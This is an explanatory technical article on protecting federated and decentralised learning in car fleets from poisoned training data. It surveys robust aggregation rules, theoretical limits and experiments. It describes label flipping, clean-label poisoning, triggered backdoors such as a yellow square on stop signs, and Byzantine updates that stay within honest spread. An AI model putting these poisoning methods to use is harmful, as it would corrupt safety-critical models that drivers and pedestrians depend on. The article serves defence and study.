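# Defending cooperative machine learning against poisoned data without labelled anomalies

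## Cooperative training, poisoned data and the missing labels

Cooperative learning methods train one machine-learning model on data that stay spread over many devices. Each device, or participant, trains a copy of the model on its own examples and shares only an update, which is the change that training made to the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output). In federated learning, a central server collects and merges the updates. In decentralised learning, the participants exchange them directly. Google's phone keyboard is a common example of a product that can learn this way, and *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025) also lists hospitals and banks among the users of this approach. Cars are a newer candidate. According to AI Sweden, the Swedish national centre for applied AI, the cars already sold are an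 untapped source of data for Zenseact, a Swedish maker of driving software.

If one car trains on corrupted data, its update carries the resulting faults into the model that every other car uses. Engineers normally deal with bad training data by having people mark it, inspecting it all in one place, or deleting it and training again. Each of these is hard to do with a fleet on the road.

### One round of training

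Let w(t) stand for the model's parameters at the start of round t. A round of federated learning runs as follows.

1. The server chooses participants for the round and sends each of them w(t).
2. Participant k trains its copy on its own nₖ examples. For each small batch it computes the gradient, which gives the direction in which the error grows fastest, and moves the parameters a short step the opposite way. After a set number of passes it arrives at parameters wₖ.
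3. It sends the server the update Δₖ = wₖ − w(t). The examples stay where they are.
4. The server merges the updates with an aggregation rule, adds the result to w(t) and so obtains w(t+1), from which the next round starts.

Federated averaging, the most common method, uses a weighted mean as its aggregation rule. Each participant's weight is its share of the examples:

w(t+1) = w(t) + Σₖ (nₖ / n) Δₖ, where n = Σₖ nₖ

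A car with 3,000 examples counts three times as much as a car with 1,000. (Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues write the training objective with an equal weight of 1/K for each of K participants, which comes to the same thing when all of them hold equally many examples.)

Nothing in the formula limits what a single term can contribute. Suppose 20 cars have equal weights and 19 of them send a change of +0.1 for one parameter. If the twentieth sends −21.9, the mean is (1.9 − 21.9) / 20 = −1, and the parameter moves the wrong way for the whole fleet. More generally, an attacker who controls a participant with weight p and knows the weighted sum S of the other updates can make the result equal any vector u by sending (u − S) / p. An aggregation rule's breakdown point is the largest share of bad participants at which its error stays bounded. The mean therefore has a breakdown point of zero, while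 rules such as the median have a higher one. The weights are also vulnerable, because if the server doesn't verify nₖ, an attacker can claim a million examples to increase its weight.

Without a server, step 4 happens in every car separately. Car i keeps its own model, trains it, sends the result to the cars within reach and then averages what it has received:

wᵢ(t+1) = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

Here vⱼ is car j's model after local training, and the weights aᵢⱼ add up to one and are zero for cars out of contact. The cars' models now differ from one another, at least for a while, and a bad update reaches a car's neighbours first, then their neighbours. No computer receives all the updates of a round. This matters for defence because bad cars that make up a small share of the fleet can be a large share of one car's contacts. Two bad cars in a fleet of a hundred are 2 per cent of it, but they could be half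 of the contacts of a car that is in touch with only four others.

### How far carmakers have got

NVIDIA runs a federated system in production to train models for self-driving vehicles. According to its paper *Federated Learning in Autonomous Vehicles Using Cross-Border Training*, the system has been in stable use for over a year, has about 30 data scientists as users and has produced a dozen models for tasks such as detecting traffic signs and predicting obstacles from radar. The company states that most of them match or beat locally trained models, but it gives no scores. The participants are two training systems in data centres rather than cars, connected through a server in Japan. The server takes updates from one at a time, in rotation, so that their gradients do not conflict. This leaves little room for a defence that compares participants, because a disagreement between the two does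 not by itself show which one is at fault.

Training inside the car is at an earlier stage, and much of the public work is Swedish. AI Sweden's *Federated Fleet Learning*, a project with Volvo Cars and Zenseact, ran from January 2023 to March 2026 and set out to make each vehicle "its own learning pipeline"; its project page describes aims but no results. *DREAM*, led by Sweden's state research institute, RISE, plans to gather a large dataset with a fleet of sensor-equipped vehicles. RISE reports that another project, FREEPORT, expected to demonstrate data processing on board at least 20 vehicles and hoped to connect 50 electric trucks by its end. Vinnova's *DART2* (2026) grant runs from June 2026 to June 2027 and funds an evaluation of NVIDIA's federated software on driving data, with organisations as the participants.

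In *From Pilot to Production*, David Solooki of Rhino Federated Computing judges that most federated projects in transport are still pilots and rarely reach production across a fleet. He blames operations more than algorithms. His company sells federated systems, so he has a commercial interest, but the Swedish projects fit his description.

Researchers who need a fleet therefore often assemble one from recordings. *Federated Foundation Models over Vehicular Networks* (2026) creates 20 participants from the Waymo Open Dataset by giving each one a 20-second clip from a single car. The clips come from several American cities and differ in weather, light and mix of objects. This is a simple case of heterogeneous data, where honest participants' data follow different distributions, so their updates will differ even if nobody interferes.

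### Ways of poisoning data

Data poisoning means corrupting training examples, or their labels, so that the trained model makes mistakes. Each example is a pair (x, y), where x is the input, such as a camera image, and y is the correct answer.

In label flipping, the attacker leaves x alone and replaces y with a wrong label. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues mention stop signs relabelled as speed limit signs. The image and its label contradict each other, so a person who looked at both would catch the error, and a good model might too.

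Clean-label poisoning removes that contradiction because the attacker changes x slightly and leaves y correct. *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues, 2026) studies a version aimed at a model that classifies the short safety messages cars broadcast to one another as benign or malicious. The attack shifts the features of benign messages towards the extremes typical of malicious ones. It keeps the label "benign", which is still true, so checking the labels would not reveal the attack. A model trained on these examples learns that benign messages can also have features typical of malicious ones, and it becomes less able to tell the two classes apart.

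A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that the model learns from poisoned data and that appears only on certain inputs. For example, an attacker might add pictures of stop signs with a small yellow square on them, all labelled as speed limits. The trained model may still recognise ordinary stop signs and fail only on those with the square. "Backdoor" refers to the result of the poisoning, whereas the other two terms refer to the part of the example that the attacker changed, so a backdoor can come from flipped labels or from clean ones. *Targeted Attacks and Defenses for Distributed Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (2025) considers compromised vehicles that alter features and labels together.

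Many of the better-known attacks on self-driving cars are evasion attacks, which fool a trained model while it is in use. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes an experiment in which a round mirror reflected sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign and a classifier misread it as 80. Poisoning happens earlier, during training, and its effects stay in the model's parameters after the attacker has gone.

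### Corrupted data and dishonest devices

Two quite different things can be wrong with a participant, and defences that handle one may be useless against the other.

In the first case, the device follows the protocol, trains on the data it has and sends the true result, but the data are corrupt. Nobody needs to have broken into the device. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues classify data poisoning as open to outsiders as well as insiders. An outsider might, for example, put a doctored sign beside a busy road, and every passing car that learns from its camera would collect poisoned data. The harm is limited because the update must still come from real training on the examples the car holds. The car will also run any filter that the carmaker installs.

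In the second case the device is a Byzantine participant, which can send any update, whether or not it follows from data. The name comes from a computer science puzzle about generals who must agree on a plan while some of them are traitors. The −21.9 in the example above is a Byzantine update. An attacker can also switch off the on-board filter, misreport the number of examples, coordinate several devices, or send updates much subtler than a huge number. According to Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues, manipulated updates often do more damage than manipulated data, especially against systems with defences, and earlier experiments showed that a small fraction of malicious updates can get past robust rules by staying within the normal spread of honest ones.

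A Byzantine participant can behave exactly like an honest one with bad data, so any defence that holds against every Byzantine participant also covers corrupted data. However, such a defence also prepares for attacks that may never happen, which tends to reduce accuracy. Which threat a carmaker should plan for depends on how well it can protect the software in its cars.

### Four conditions

Four restrictions make the problem hard in a vehicle, and each rules out a standard remedy. Plain federated averaging trivially meets all four because it performs no checks.

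The first is that there are no anomaly labels. An anomaly label marks a training example as corrupt or sound, unlike a task label, which names what the picture shows. (The two are close in the study by Sagduyu and colleagues, where the task is itself to spot malicious messages, but no label there records whether somebody has tampered with a training example.) With enough anomaly labels, an engineer could train a classifier to filter the remaining data. But people would have to do the labelling, and driving data mostly arrive without even task labels. For this reason, RISE plans to train with mainly unannotated data, using self-supervised learning, in which a model learns from the structure of the data instead of from human answers. "We need a way to annotate data at the edge", Zenseact told AI Sweden, the edge being the car. Labelled examples of old attacks would also be of doubtful use against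 a new one.

A smaller stock of examples known to be clean would allow a test that needs less labelling. The server could apply each update to the model, measure the error on these trusted data and reject any update that made it worse. The second condition, no trusted data, rules this out. The condition is reasonable because a few thousand hand-checked images, which a carmaker could surely afford, would not cover all the conditions its vehicles meet. Images from Gothenburg in June are a poor test of an update learned in snow, or on roads where the signs look different. The images also go out of date. RISE points out that sensors and hardware often change when a new vehicle platform arrives, and somebody would then have to check images from the new cameras by hand.

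Third, no raw data leave the device. This rules out central cleaning, in which engineers pool all examples, search them for duplicates and outliers, and delete what looks wrong. One reason to keep data local is privacy. Zenseact mentions drivers who travel to sensitive destinations and pedestrians who happen to be in view, and AI Sweden adds government buildings, military sites and private property. Another reason is the law. NVIDIA cites the data-protection rules of China, the European Union and Korea as limits on moving recordings across borders. Sending the video would also take a great deal of bandwidth. Model updates also use bandwidth (one 200-megabyte NVIDIA model grew in transfer until the engineers fixed the conversion), and they do not guarantee privacy, because an attacker can sometimes reconstruct training data from gradients.

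Carmakers can choose whether to adopt this third condition, and not all do. La Tribune Auto's *Les données et images issues des systèmes d'assistance* describes a Volkswagen plan to collect camera images from customers' cars, with the driver's consent, when an event such as emergency braking triggers an upload. A company that does this can inspect some of its data centrally, but it still cannot see the millions of uneventful frames a car might train on between those events.

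The last condition, no full retraining, rules out deleting the bad data and training again from the start, which would work best once the source of the bad data is known. NVIDIA's training sessions can last for days or weeks, even in data centres. Retraining across a fleet would need thousands of cars to come online again for every round, and meanwhile either the poisoned model stays in use or the function is switched off. The old data may also no longer exist, since on-board storage is limited and a car may learn from a stream of images that it then discards.

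### What an unlabelled anomaly might be

A defence may find an anomaly, such as a cluster of strange images in one car or an update that points away from all the others. An attacker may have planted it. It may also come from a dirty lens or a misaligned camera, in which case the data are harmful but nobody is attacking. Or the car may have recorded a rare but real event. Gupta and Passerone list emergency vehicles, unplanned roadworks, breakdowns, accidents and sudden changes of weather among the events a vision system must handle.

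Each case needs a different response. Poisoned data should be removed, while a car with a faulty camera needs repair and can rejoin afterwards. Data from rare events should be kept because it is worth more than most of the other data. Capturing such events is a good part of the reason for cooperating, and NVIDIA cites uncommon scenarios that are missing from some countries' recordings as a motive for its system. A defence that discards everything unusual would remove the poison, but also the rare events the model most needs to learn from.

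Better statistics cannot always distinguish poisoned data from a real change. Imagine that 98 cars out of 100 hold pictures of a junction with a 60 km/h sign, and that two hold pictures of the same junction with an 80 km/h sign. The road authority may have changed the limit this morning, or an attacker may have doctored the pictures in those two cars. If the doctoring is good, the data are the same in both cases, so any rule that uses only the data must give the same verdict in both and be wrong in one. A defence without labels therefore always relies on an assumption from outside the data, such as that most participants are honest or that a real change will soon show up in other cars too, and it fails where that assumption is false.

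Honest data can even look harmful by the most direct test. In AI Sweden's *Fleet Learning Örebro*, a small project on Zenseact's open driving dataset, the participants left out the recordings from Great Britain, where people drive on the left, and the test loss (the error on the test data) fell from 2.08 to 1.89. This compares only two runs, so chance may explain part of the gap. Still, a filter that kept only data that lowers the test loss would have removed all the correct data from Great Britain, and the model would have had to drive there without having trained on any of it.

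### Measuring the damage

Experiments on poisoning report two numbers. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary, uncorrupted test inputs that the model f answers correctly. Attack success rate is the share of targeted inputs on which the poisoned model gives the answer that the attacker wants. With T for the clean test set, A for the set of targeted inputs and y* for the attacker's answer:

clean accuracy = (number of x in T with f(x) = y) / |T|

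attack success rate = (number of x in A with f(x) = y*) / |A|

If an attacker relabels stop signs as speed limits, A contains the stop signs. For a backdoor, A contains the inputs with the trigger, except those whose correct answer is y*.

Neither clean accuracy nor attack success rate is enough alone. Suppose a test set of 10,000 images includes 100 stop signs, and a poisoned model labels 80 of them as speed limits but is otherwise as good as before. If the unpoisoned model got every stop sign right, clean accuracy has dropped by only 0.8 percentage points, which could pass for noise between two training runs, while the attack success rate is 80 per cent. A backdoor can cause no loss of clean accuracy at all. A low attack success rate is not enough either, because a server that rejected every update would keep it low but learn nothing. If an attack doesn't aim for a particular wrong answer,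 there is no y*, and the drop in clean accuracy measures its success.

Two comparisons make the figures easier to interpret. One is the attack success rate of an unpoisoned model, which is seldom exactly zero because ordinary models make mistakes too. The other is clean accuracy with the defence on and no attacker present, which shows how much the defence itself reduces accuracy. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues report that defences in federated systems for ranking search results sometimes lowered performance when nobody was attacking.

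Both measures also require knowledge that the defence lacks under the four conditions. Measuring clean accuracy requires test inputs with correct answers, and measuring attack success requires knowing what the attacker wanted. An experimenter who planted the poison has both. The operator of a real fleet may have a decent test set for ordinary driving, but cannot compute the success rate of an attack that nobody has noticed. The operator therefore has to choose a defence based on experiments with attacks that researchers have already thought of.

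## Replacing the average with a robust one

The oldest defences change only the last step of a round, in which the server merges the updates. Instead of taking their mean, the server computes a summary that a few extreme values cannot shift far. These rules meet all four conditions. They need no anomaly labels or trusted data, the examples stay in the cars, and they work during training, so nobody has to retrain the model. They do not repair a model that was poisoned in earlier rounds. They also assume that most participants are honest and that honest participants send similar updates.

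### Five rules

Let n now be the number of participants in a round and f the number of bad ones. Participant i sends an update xᵢ, a list of d numbers, one for each parameter. Every participant has the same weight, so an attacker can't gain influence by claiming to have a million examples.

The coordinate-wise median treats each parameter separately. The server sorts the n values it received for that parameter and takes the middle one, or the mean of the middle two if n is even.

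The trimmed mean also works parameter by parameter. The server sorts the values so that x(1) ≤ x(2) ≤ … ≤ x(n), discards the f smallest and the f largest, and averages the rest:

trimmed mean = (x(f+1) + … + x(n−f)) / (n − 2f)

The geometric median treats a whole update as one point in a space with d dimensions. It is the point v with the smallest total distance to all the updates, where ‖·‖ is ordinary straight-line length:

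geometric median = the v that minimises Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − v‖

No formula gives the geometric median directly, so the server approximates it. It starts from a guess v, takes a weighted mean in which each update xᵢ has weight 1/‖xᵢ − v‖, and repeats this with the result as the new guess. Distant updates therefore count for less. The geometric median can differ a great deal from the coordinate-wise median. Suppose three cars have each learned something different and send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0), which discards what all three cars learned, while the geometric median is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), the same as the mean.

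Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed in 2017, picks one participant's update and discards all the others.

1. The server computes the squared distance ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² between every pair of updates.
2. For each update, it adds up the squared distances to the n − f − 2 nearest others. The sum is that update's score.
3. It returns the update with the lowest score.

Centred clipping keeps every update but limits its pull. The server starts from a guess v, usually the result of the previous round, and shortens any update that lies further from v than a radius τ:

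result = v + (1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ − v) · min(1, τ / ‖xᵢ − v‖)

The server can repeat the step within a round, using the result as the new v. Without a server, a car can use its own model as v, a variant called self-centred clipping. In *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) point out that the right τ depends on how much honest updates differ, which changes during training. In their experiments they fixed it at 10/(1 − β), where β is the momentum setting described below. In a companion paper, *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020), the same three researchers tried values of τ of 0.1, 10 and 1,000 and found the final accuracy very stable, so a rough guess may be enough in practice.

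### Five vehicles, one parameter

Five vehicles send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and a poisoned −6 for one parameter. The four honest values average 1.05. The mean of all five is −1.8 / 5 = −0.36, so the parameter moves the wrong way. The median is 1.0. If the server trims one value at each end, it drops −6 and 1.2, and the other three average 1.0.

For Krum with f = 1, each value's score is the sum of its squared distances to its 5 − 1 − 2 = 2 nearest neighbours. The value 1.0 has neighbours 0.9 and 1.1, so it scores 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. The value 1.1 also scores 0.02, 0.9 and 1.2 each score 0.05, and −6 scores 96.61. Krum returns 1.0 or 1.1, depending on how the software breaks the tie. With centred clipping at v = 0.8 and τ = 0.5, the poisoned car's difference from v is clipped from −6.8 to −0.5, and the result is 0.8 + (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.4 − 0.5) / 5 = 0.9.

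If the −6 is replaced with an honest 3.0 from a car that has driven on a rare kind of road, the mean is 1.44, which is the right answer because all the values are now honest. The median is 1.1, and it would still be 1.1 if the car had sent 30, because the median depends on how many values lie above the middle but not on how far above it they are. Krum's output is the same as it was with −6.

| Rule | Setting required in advance | Computing cost | Result with −6 | Result with 3.0 |
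|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | none | dn | −0.36 | 1.44 |
| Coordinate-wise median | none | dn | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Trimmed mean | f | dn log n | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Geometric median | precision ε | dn + d/ε² | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Krum | f | dn² | 1.0 or 1.1 | 1.0 or 1.1 |
| Centred clipping | τ and v | dn per step | 0.9 | 1.1 |

*Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) gives the growth rates, without constant factors, for the computation needed by the two medians, the trimmed mean and Krum. With 100 participants and a model of 50 million parameters (about 200 megabytes), Krum compares 4,950 pairs of updates per round, which means squaring about 250 billion differences, and a data centre can do that easily.

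### How many bad participants a rule can take

With five cars, the median tolerates two bad ones. If the values are −6, −6, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, the median is 0.9. If a third car sent −6 instead of its honest value, the median would be −6. The breakdown point is therefore one half, and no rule can do better, because a bad majority can pass itself off as the honest group. A trimmed mean tolerates only f bad cars, where f is the number the server has assumed. If the server assumes f = 1 in the same example, it trims one value at each end, which leaves −6, 0.9 and 1.0, with a mean of −1.37.

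Setting f high as a precaution can make Krum less safe. Krum's guarantee requires n > 2f + 2, but the software runs whenever n − f − 2 is at least 1. With five cars and f = 2, each score covers only one neighbour. The two cars that both sent −6 are at distance zero from each other, so they have the lowest scores and Krum returns −6. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) separates these two requirements for a system of four participants, where Krum with f = 1 can be computed and worked in the tests, but has no guarantee. With four participants, the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean with f = 1 are the same rule, since both average the two middle values. A car in contact with only a few others would face the same difficulty.

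The operator has to guess f from how many cars an attacker could plausibly reach, because counting the bad cars would require anomaly labels that the operator lacks.

### The error that heterogeneous data leave behind

If all honest participants had the same data, their updates would differ only by chance, and the server could average out the noise over many rounds. But in a fleet, a city car and a mountain car send different updates no matter how long they train. In *Robust Distributed Learning*, Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023) worked out the least damage these differences can do.

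Let Lᵢ(w) be participant i's average error with parameters w, let H be the set of honest participants, and let L_H be the mean of their errors. The symbol ∇ denotes the gradient. The analysis assumes that for every w

(1/|H|) Σ ‖∇Lᵢ(w) − ∇L_H(w)‖² ≤ G² + B² ‖∇L_H(w)‖², where the sum runs over i in H

G measures the disagreement that remains at the best shared model, where the average gradient is zero. B measures how fast disagreement grows as the model moves away from that point. Suppose also that L_H is smooth (its slope does not change abruptly) and strongly convex (it has a single valley with curvature of at least μ), that G > 0 and that 0 < f < n/2. Then an algorithm can guarantee an error within ε of the best possible only if

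f/n < 1 / (2 + B²) and ε ≥ (1 / 8μ) · f G² / (n − (2 + B²) f)

This holds for every algorithm. The breakdown point falls from the usual one half when B = 0 to a quarter when B² = 2. The unavoidable error also rises steeply as the share of bad cars approaches the breakdown point. In a fleet of 100 with B² = 2, the fraction f / (n − 4f) is 1/6 for ten bad cars and 1 for twenty, so doubling the number of bad cars makes the error six times as large.

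The proof uses two fleets that look identical to the server. In both, one group of f cars pulls the parameter towards some value z, a second group of f cars pulls it firmly towards 0, and the remaining cars pull it weakly towards 0. In one fleet the first group is honest and the second is bad, and in the other the roles are swapped. As with the changed speed limit, the server receives the same updates either way, so it produces the same model for both fleets and is wrong for at least one. More rounds don't help, because the messages remain the same in both. The weak pull of the remaining cars explains why B matters. If most cars have little data on snow, the few that have more largely determine the right answer, and a few bad cars can imitate them.

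A matching result shows how close an actual rule comes. Call a rule (f, κ)-robust if, for any group of n − f updates, the squared distance between its output and the group's mean is at most κ times the group's variance. With exact gradients from all the honest participants in each of T steps, a step size of 1/L (where L is the smoothness constant) and κB² < 1,

mean of ‖∇L_H(w)‖² over the T steps ≤ κG² / (1 − κB²) + 2L (L_H(w₀) − L*) / ((1 − κB²) T)

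where w₀ is the starting model and L* the lowest possible value of L_H. Only the second term shrinks with more training. The bound doesn't require a single valley, so it also covers smooth neural networks, though it then promises a small gradient and not a small error. Nor does it describe federated averaging as carmakers would run it, in which each car makes many steps on small batches before it reports.

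*Fixing by Mixing* gives κ for the common rules, leaving out constant factors. With r = f / (n − 2f), the best possible κ is r, the trimmed mean has r(1 + r), Krum has 1 + r, and both medians have (1 + r)². As f falls to zero, κ also falls to zero for the trimmed mean but stays at about 1 for Krum and the medians, so their output can differ from the honest mean even when there is no attacker.

Experiments support the lower breakdown point. Allouah and colleagues trained a simple classifier on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with ten honest participants who each held images of only one digit. Bad participants sent their gradients with the sign reversed. The server used nearest-neighbour mixing (explained below) followed by the trimmed mean, Krum or one of the medians. Every combination failed once more than a quarter of the participants were bad.

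The permanent term disappears if G = 0, because a single model then suits every honest participant perfectly and their gradients all vanish at the same point. Karimireddy and colleagues prove convergence for this case if B² times the share of bad participants is small enough, and they expect very large models to come close to G = 0 in practice. G cannot be 0 when honest cars have different answers for the same input, such as an old and a new speed limit at one junction.

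### Making honest updates more alike

The bounds suggest a remedy: reduce the spread of the honest updates before the robust rule sees them.

Momentum does this inside each car. A car computes its gradient g from a small batch of images, so the gradient jumps around from step to step, and a small attack can hide in that noise. With momentum the car sends a running average instead:

m(t) = β m(t−1) + (1 − β) g(t)

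With β = 0.9, each participant's running average covers roughly the last ten gradients. This reduces the noise, so a small push that an attacker repeats in every round is harder to hide. The difference between city and mountain cars remains, because it is not noise. The method also suits participants who join every round better than cars that join one round in a hundred, because the cars' running averages would be out of date.

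In Karimireddy and colleagues' bucketing method, the server shuffles the updates at random, puts them into buckets of s, averages each bucket and applies the robust rule to the averages. If half of a large fleet sends +1 and half sends −1, the true mean is about 0, but the median is +1 or −1. With buckets of two, about half of the averages are 0, and so is their median. Bucketing divides the variance of honest values by s, but one bad update spoils a whole bucket. If five of 25 cars are bad, or 20 per cent, they can spoil five of the 13 averages in buckets of two, or 38 per cent. Choosing s by the theory again requires an estimate of the share of bad participants, though the experiments mostly used s = 2.

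Nearest-neighbour mixing, from *Fixing by Mixing*, involves no chance. The server replaces each update with the average of its n − f nearest updates, itself included:

yᵢ = (1 / (n − f)) × (sum of the n − f updates nearest to xᵢ)

It then applies the median or another rule to the yᵢ. The computation scales as dn², as for Krum, and the server again has to assume a value for f. In the five-vehicle example with f = 1, each honest value becomes the average of the four honest values, 1.05, while −6 becomes −0.75. The median of the mixed values is therefore 1.05, the honest mean. If the fifth value is an honest 3.0 instead of −6, the result is still 1.05, which is further from the correct mean of 1.44 than the plain median's 1.1. Mixing can thus capture the common view more precisely but suppress honest data from a rare road more strongly.

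Under attack, a robust average gives a much more accurate model than a plain one. *Fixing by Mixing* tested 17 participants, four of them bad, on MNIST with very uneven data and five kinds of attack. Without bad participants, plain averaging reached 98.0 per cent accuracy. The table gives each rule's accuracy under the attack that hurt it most.

| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With nearest-neighbour mixing |
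|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |

Guessing among ten digits gives 10 per cent accuracy. Bucketing does poorly here partly because, in buckets of two, four bad updates can spoil four of nine averages. The figures are also slightly optimistic, because each is the highest accuracy during the run, and an operator without a labelled test set couldn't tell when to stop. Even by this measure, the best combination is 19 points below the attack-free result. Under one of the attacks, the geometric median was more accurate without mixing (92.0 per cent) than with it (81.3 per cent).

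### The price when nobody attacks

Most fleets will have no attacker most of the time, and a robust rule has drawbacks even then. One is lower sample efficiency, meaning that the server gets a less precise result from the same number of participants. For normally distributed values, the variance of a median is about π/2, or 1.57, times that of a mean, so the server needs about 157 cars to match the precision of a mean over 100. Krum keeps a single update and uses the others only to choose it.

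Vlaski, Schroth and colleagues (2022), in *Robust and Efficient Aggregation for Distributed Learning*, show this loss in a simulation with 32 participants and a ten-parameter model, where the median ends further from the truth than the mean when nobody misbehaves. They propose the MM-estimator as a remedy. For each parameter, the server starts from the median and measures the typical distance of values from it. It then computes a weighted mean that gives almost full weight to values near the centre and none to values many times that distance away, and repeats this until the result settles. In the simulation, this matched plain averaging when there was no attack and still withstood bad participants. But the attack was easy to detect because the bad participants added a large constant to every parameter, and the convergence proof assumes that the weights are near one for honest participants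 and near zero for the rest. In the five-vehicle example, the method gives 1.05 with either the poisoned −6 or the honest 3.0, because the honest value also gets a weight of zero.

When honest participants' data differ, the loss can be much worse than a little extra noise. Karimireddy and colleagues trained on MNIST with 20 honest participants and no attacker, first with the same mix of digits everywhere and then with data in which some digits were much rarer than others.

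| Rule | Same data everywhere | Uneven data | Uneven data, buckets of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 98.8% | 98.8% | 98.7% |
| Krum | 98.0% | 89.9% | 93.3% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 97.7% | 80.4% | 95.6% |
| Geometric median | 98.6% | 82.6% | 97.3% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% | 98.8% |

According to the researchers, models trained with the rules that fell below 90 per cent had learned to recognise only the two or three most common digits. A comparable driving model would handle motorways but not roadworks. Centred clipping lost no accuracy, because with a generous radius it hardly changes honest updates. Karimireddy and colleagues recommend it for practical use.

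*XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) gives newer figures. With 50 participants and no attacker, accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, was 86.5 per cent with the mean, 82.4 with the coordinate-wise median, 80.4 with the trimmed mean and 81.6 with Multi-Krum, which averages several low-scoring updates instead of keeping one. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, all four were within one point of each other, and in one of the other set-ups Multi-Krum beat the mean. The accuracy lost by replacing the mean therefore depends heavily on the task, and a carmaker would have to measure it on driving data.

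### Limiting the size of an update

A norm limit is a simpler restriction. The norm of an update is its length ‖x‖, and the server shortens any update longer than τ before it takes the mean:

x → x · min(1, τ / ‖x‖)

This is centred clipping around v = 0, so it also meets the four conditions. With τ = 1.5, the mean in the five-vehicle example is (4.2 − 1.5) / 5 = 0.54 with the poisoned value and (4.2 + 1.5) / 5 = 1.14 with the honest 3.0. A participant can shift the mean by at most τ/n from where a zero update would have left it, though the limit doesn't identify the attacker. Someone still has to choose τ, and if bad participants all push the same way, their shifts add up.

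The other rules conflict with secure aggregation, a problem that a norm limit can avoid. Many federated systems use secure aggregation because updates can reveal training data. Participants add random masks that cancel out in the total, so the server learns only the sum of the updates. It therefore cannot sort the updates' values, compute distances between them, or shorten any single update itself.

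RoFL, a system for making secure federated learning robust, has participants prove that they kept to the limit. Each participant sends its masked update with a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the numbers without revealing them, and a zero-knowledge proof, which shows the server that the numbers satisfy a condition and discloses nothing else about them. The condition can be that every number lies within a set range, or that the sum of their squares is at most τ². The server checks the proofs and excludes any participant whose proof fails. The commitments can be added together without being opened, so the server can also check that the total matches them. In the example, the car with −6 could not produce a valid proof, but it could send −1.5 instead. The honest car with 3.0 would have to shorten its update to 1.5 to take part. The proofs require the most computation, and the work grows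 with the number of parameters, so a model with tens of millions of them is a heavy load for a car's computer.

A limit on length leaves direction alone. Divergence-based adaptive aggregation, which Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) introduced in January 2026, does the opposite. The server keeps a reference direction r, a running average of past merged updates, and each participant turns its update g towards it:

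λ = c (1 − cos(g, r)), with c between 0 and 1

v = (1 − λ) g + λ (‖g‖ / ‖r‖) r

Here cos(g, r) is 1 if g and r point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. With c = 0.5, an update at right angles to r becomes half itself and half reference, so an update from a rare road keeps some influence. This basic version, DRAG, meets the four conditions, but it is designed for uneven data, not attacks. The participants make the correction themselves, so a Byzantine one can skip it. Even if the car with −6 applied the correction, the formula would turn −6 into +6, because it keeps the length, and the mean would be 2.04. Xiao and colleagues designed a second version, BR-DRAG, for attacks, in which the server derives r from a small set of vetted examples and also rescales the updates. BR-DRAG no longer depends on an honest majority, but it breaks the condition of no trusted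 data.

### Attacks that stay within the accepted range

Few attackers would send a value as obvious as −6. If several bad participants shift their updates slightly in the same direction, within the normal spread of honest ones, the small errors get past the rules and accumulate over the rounds. The more the honest cars differ from one another, the more room attackers have. Bad participants can also do harm without sending false values. Karimireddy and colleagues had five of 25 participants copy one honest participant, which gave that participant's data six times their proper weight. On uneven data, accuracy was 37.3 per cent with Krum, 64.3 with the coordinate-wise median and 78.9 with the geometric median, compared with 92.7 with the plain mean. The plain mean can therefore be the safer choice in such cases.

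In April 2026, Mouri and colleagues tested an attack in which compromised devices share a goal but never communicate, and each sees only its own data and the shared model. Researchers had long assumed that attackers must exchange information to stay inconspicuous. With a fifth of the participants compromised, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 77 points with the plain mean, 51 with the trimmed mean, 26 with the coordinate-wise median and 22 with Multi-Krum. On MNIST the losses were 81, 15, 12 and 13 points respectively. The robust rules reduced the losses, but a driving function that loses a fifth of its accuracy is unusable. In all but one of the datasets, the participants' data followed the same distribution, which is the easy case for these rules. Of the defences tested, only FLTrust, which relies on trusted data at the server, kept the loss below ten points in all eight set-ups.

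An attacker would have to break into many cars to compromise a fifth of a fleet one at a time, but Mouri and colleagues argue that malware or a compromised software update could reach them together. This is plausible because cars of the same model tend to run the same software.

Averages over several attacks can hide a collapse. In the July 2026 tests of *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026), Krum scored above 90 per cent in most conditions at one level of unevenness, but about 10 per cent in the worst. In another condition it averaged 71 per cent with a standard deviation of 37 points. Some runs evidently went well while others failed almost completely, and an operator gets only one run.

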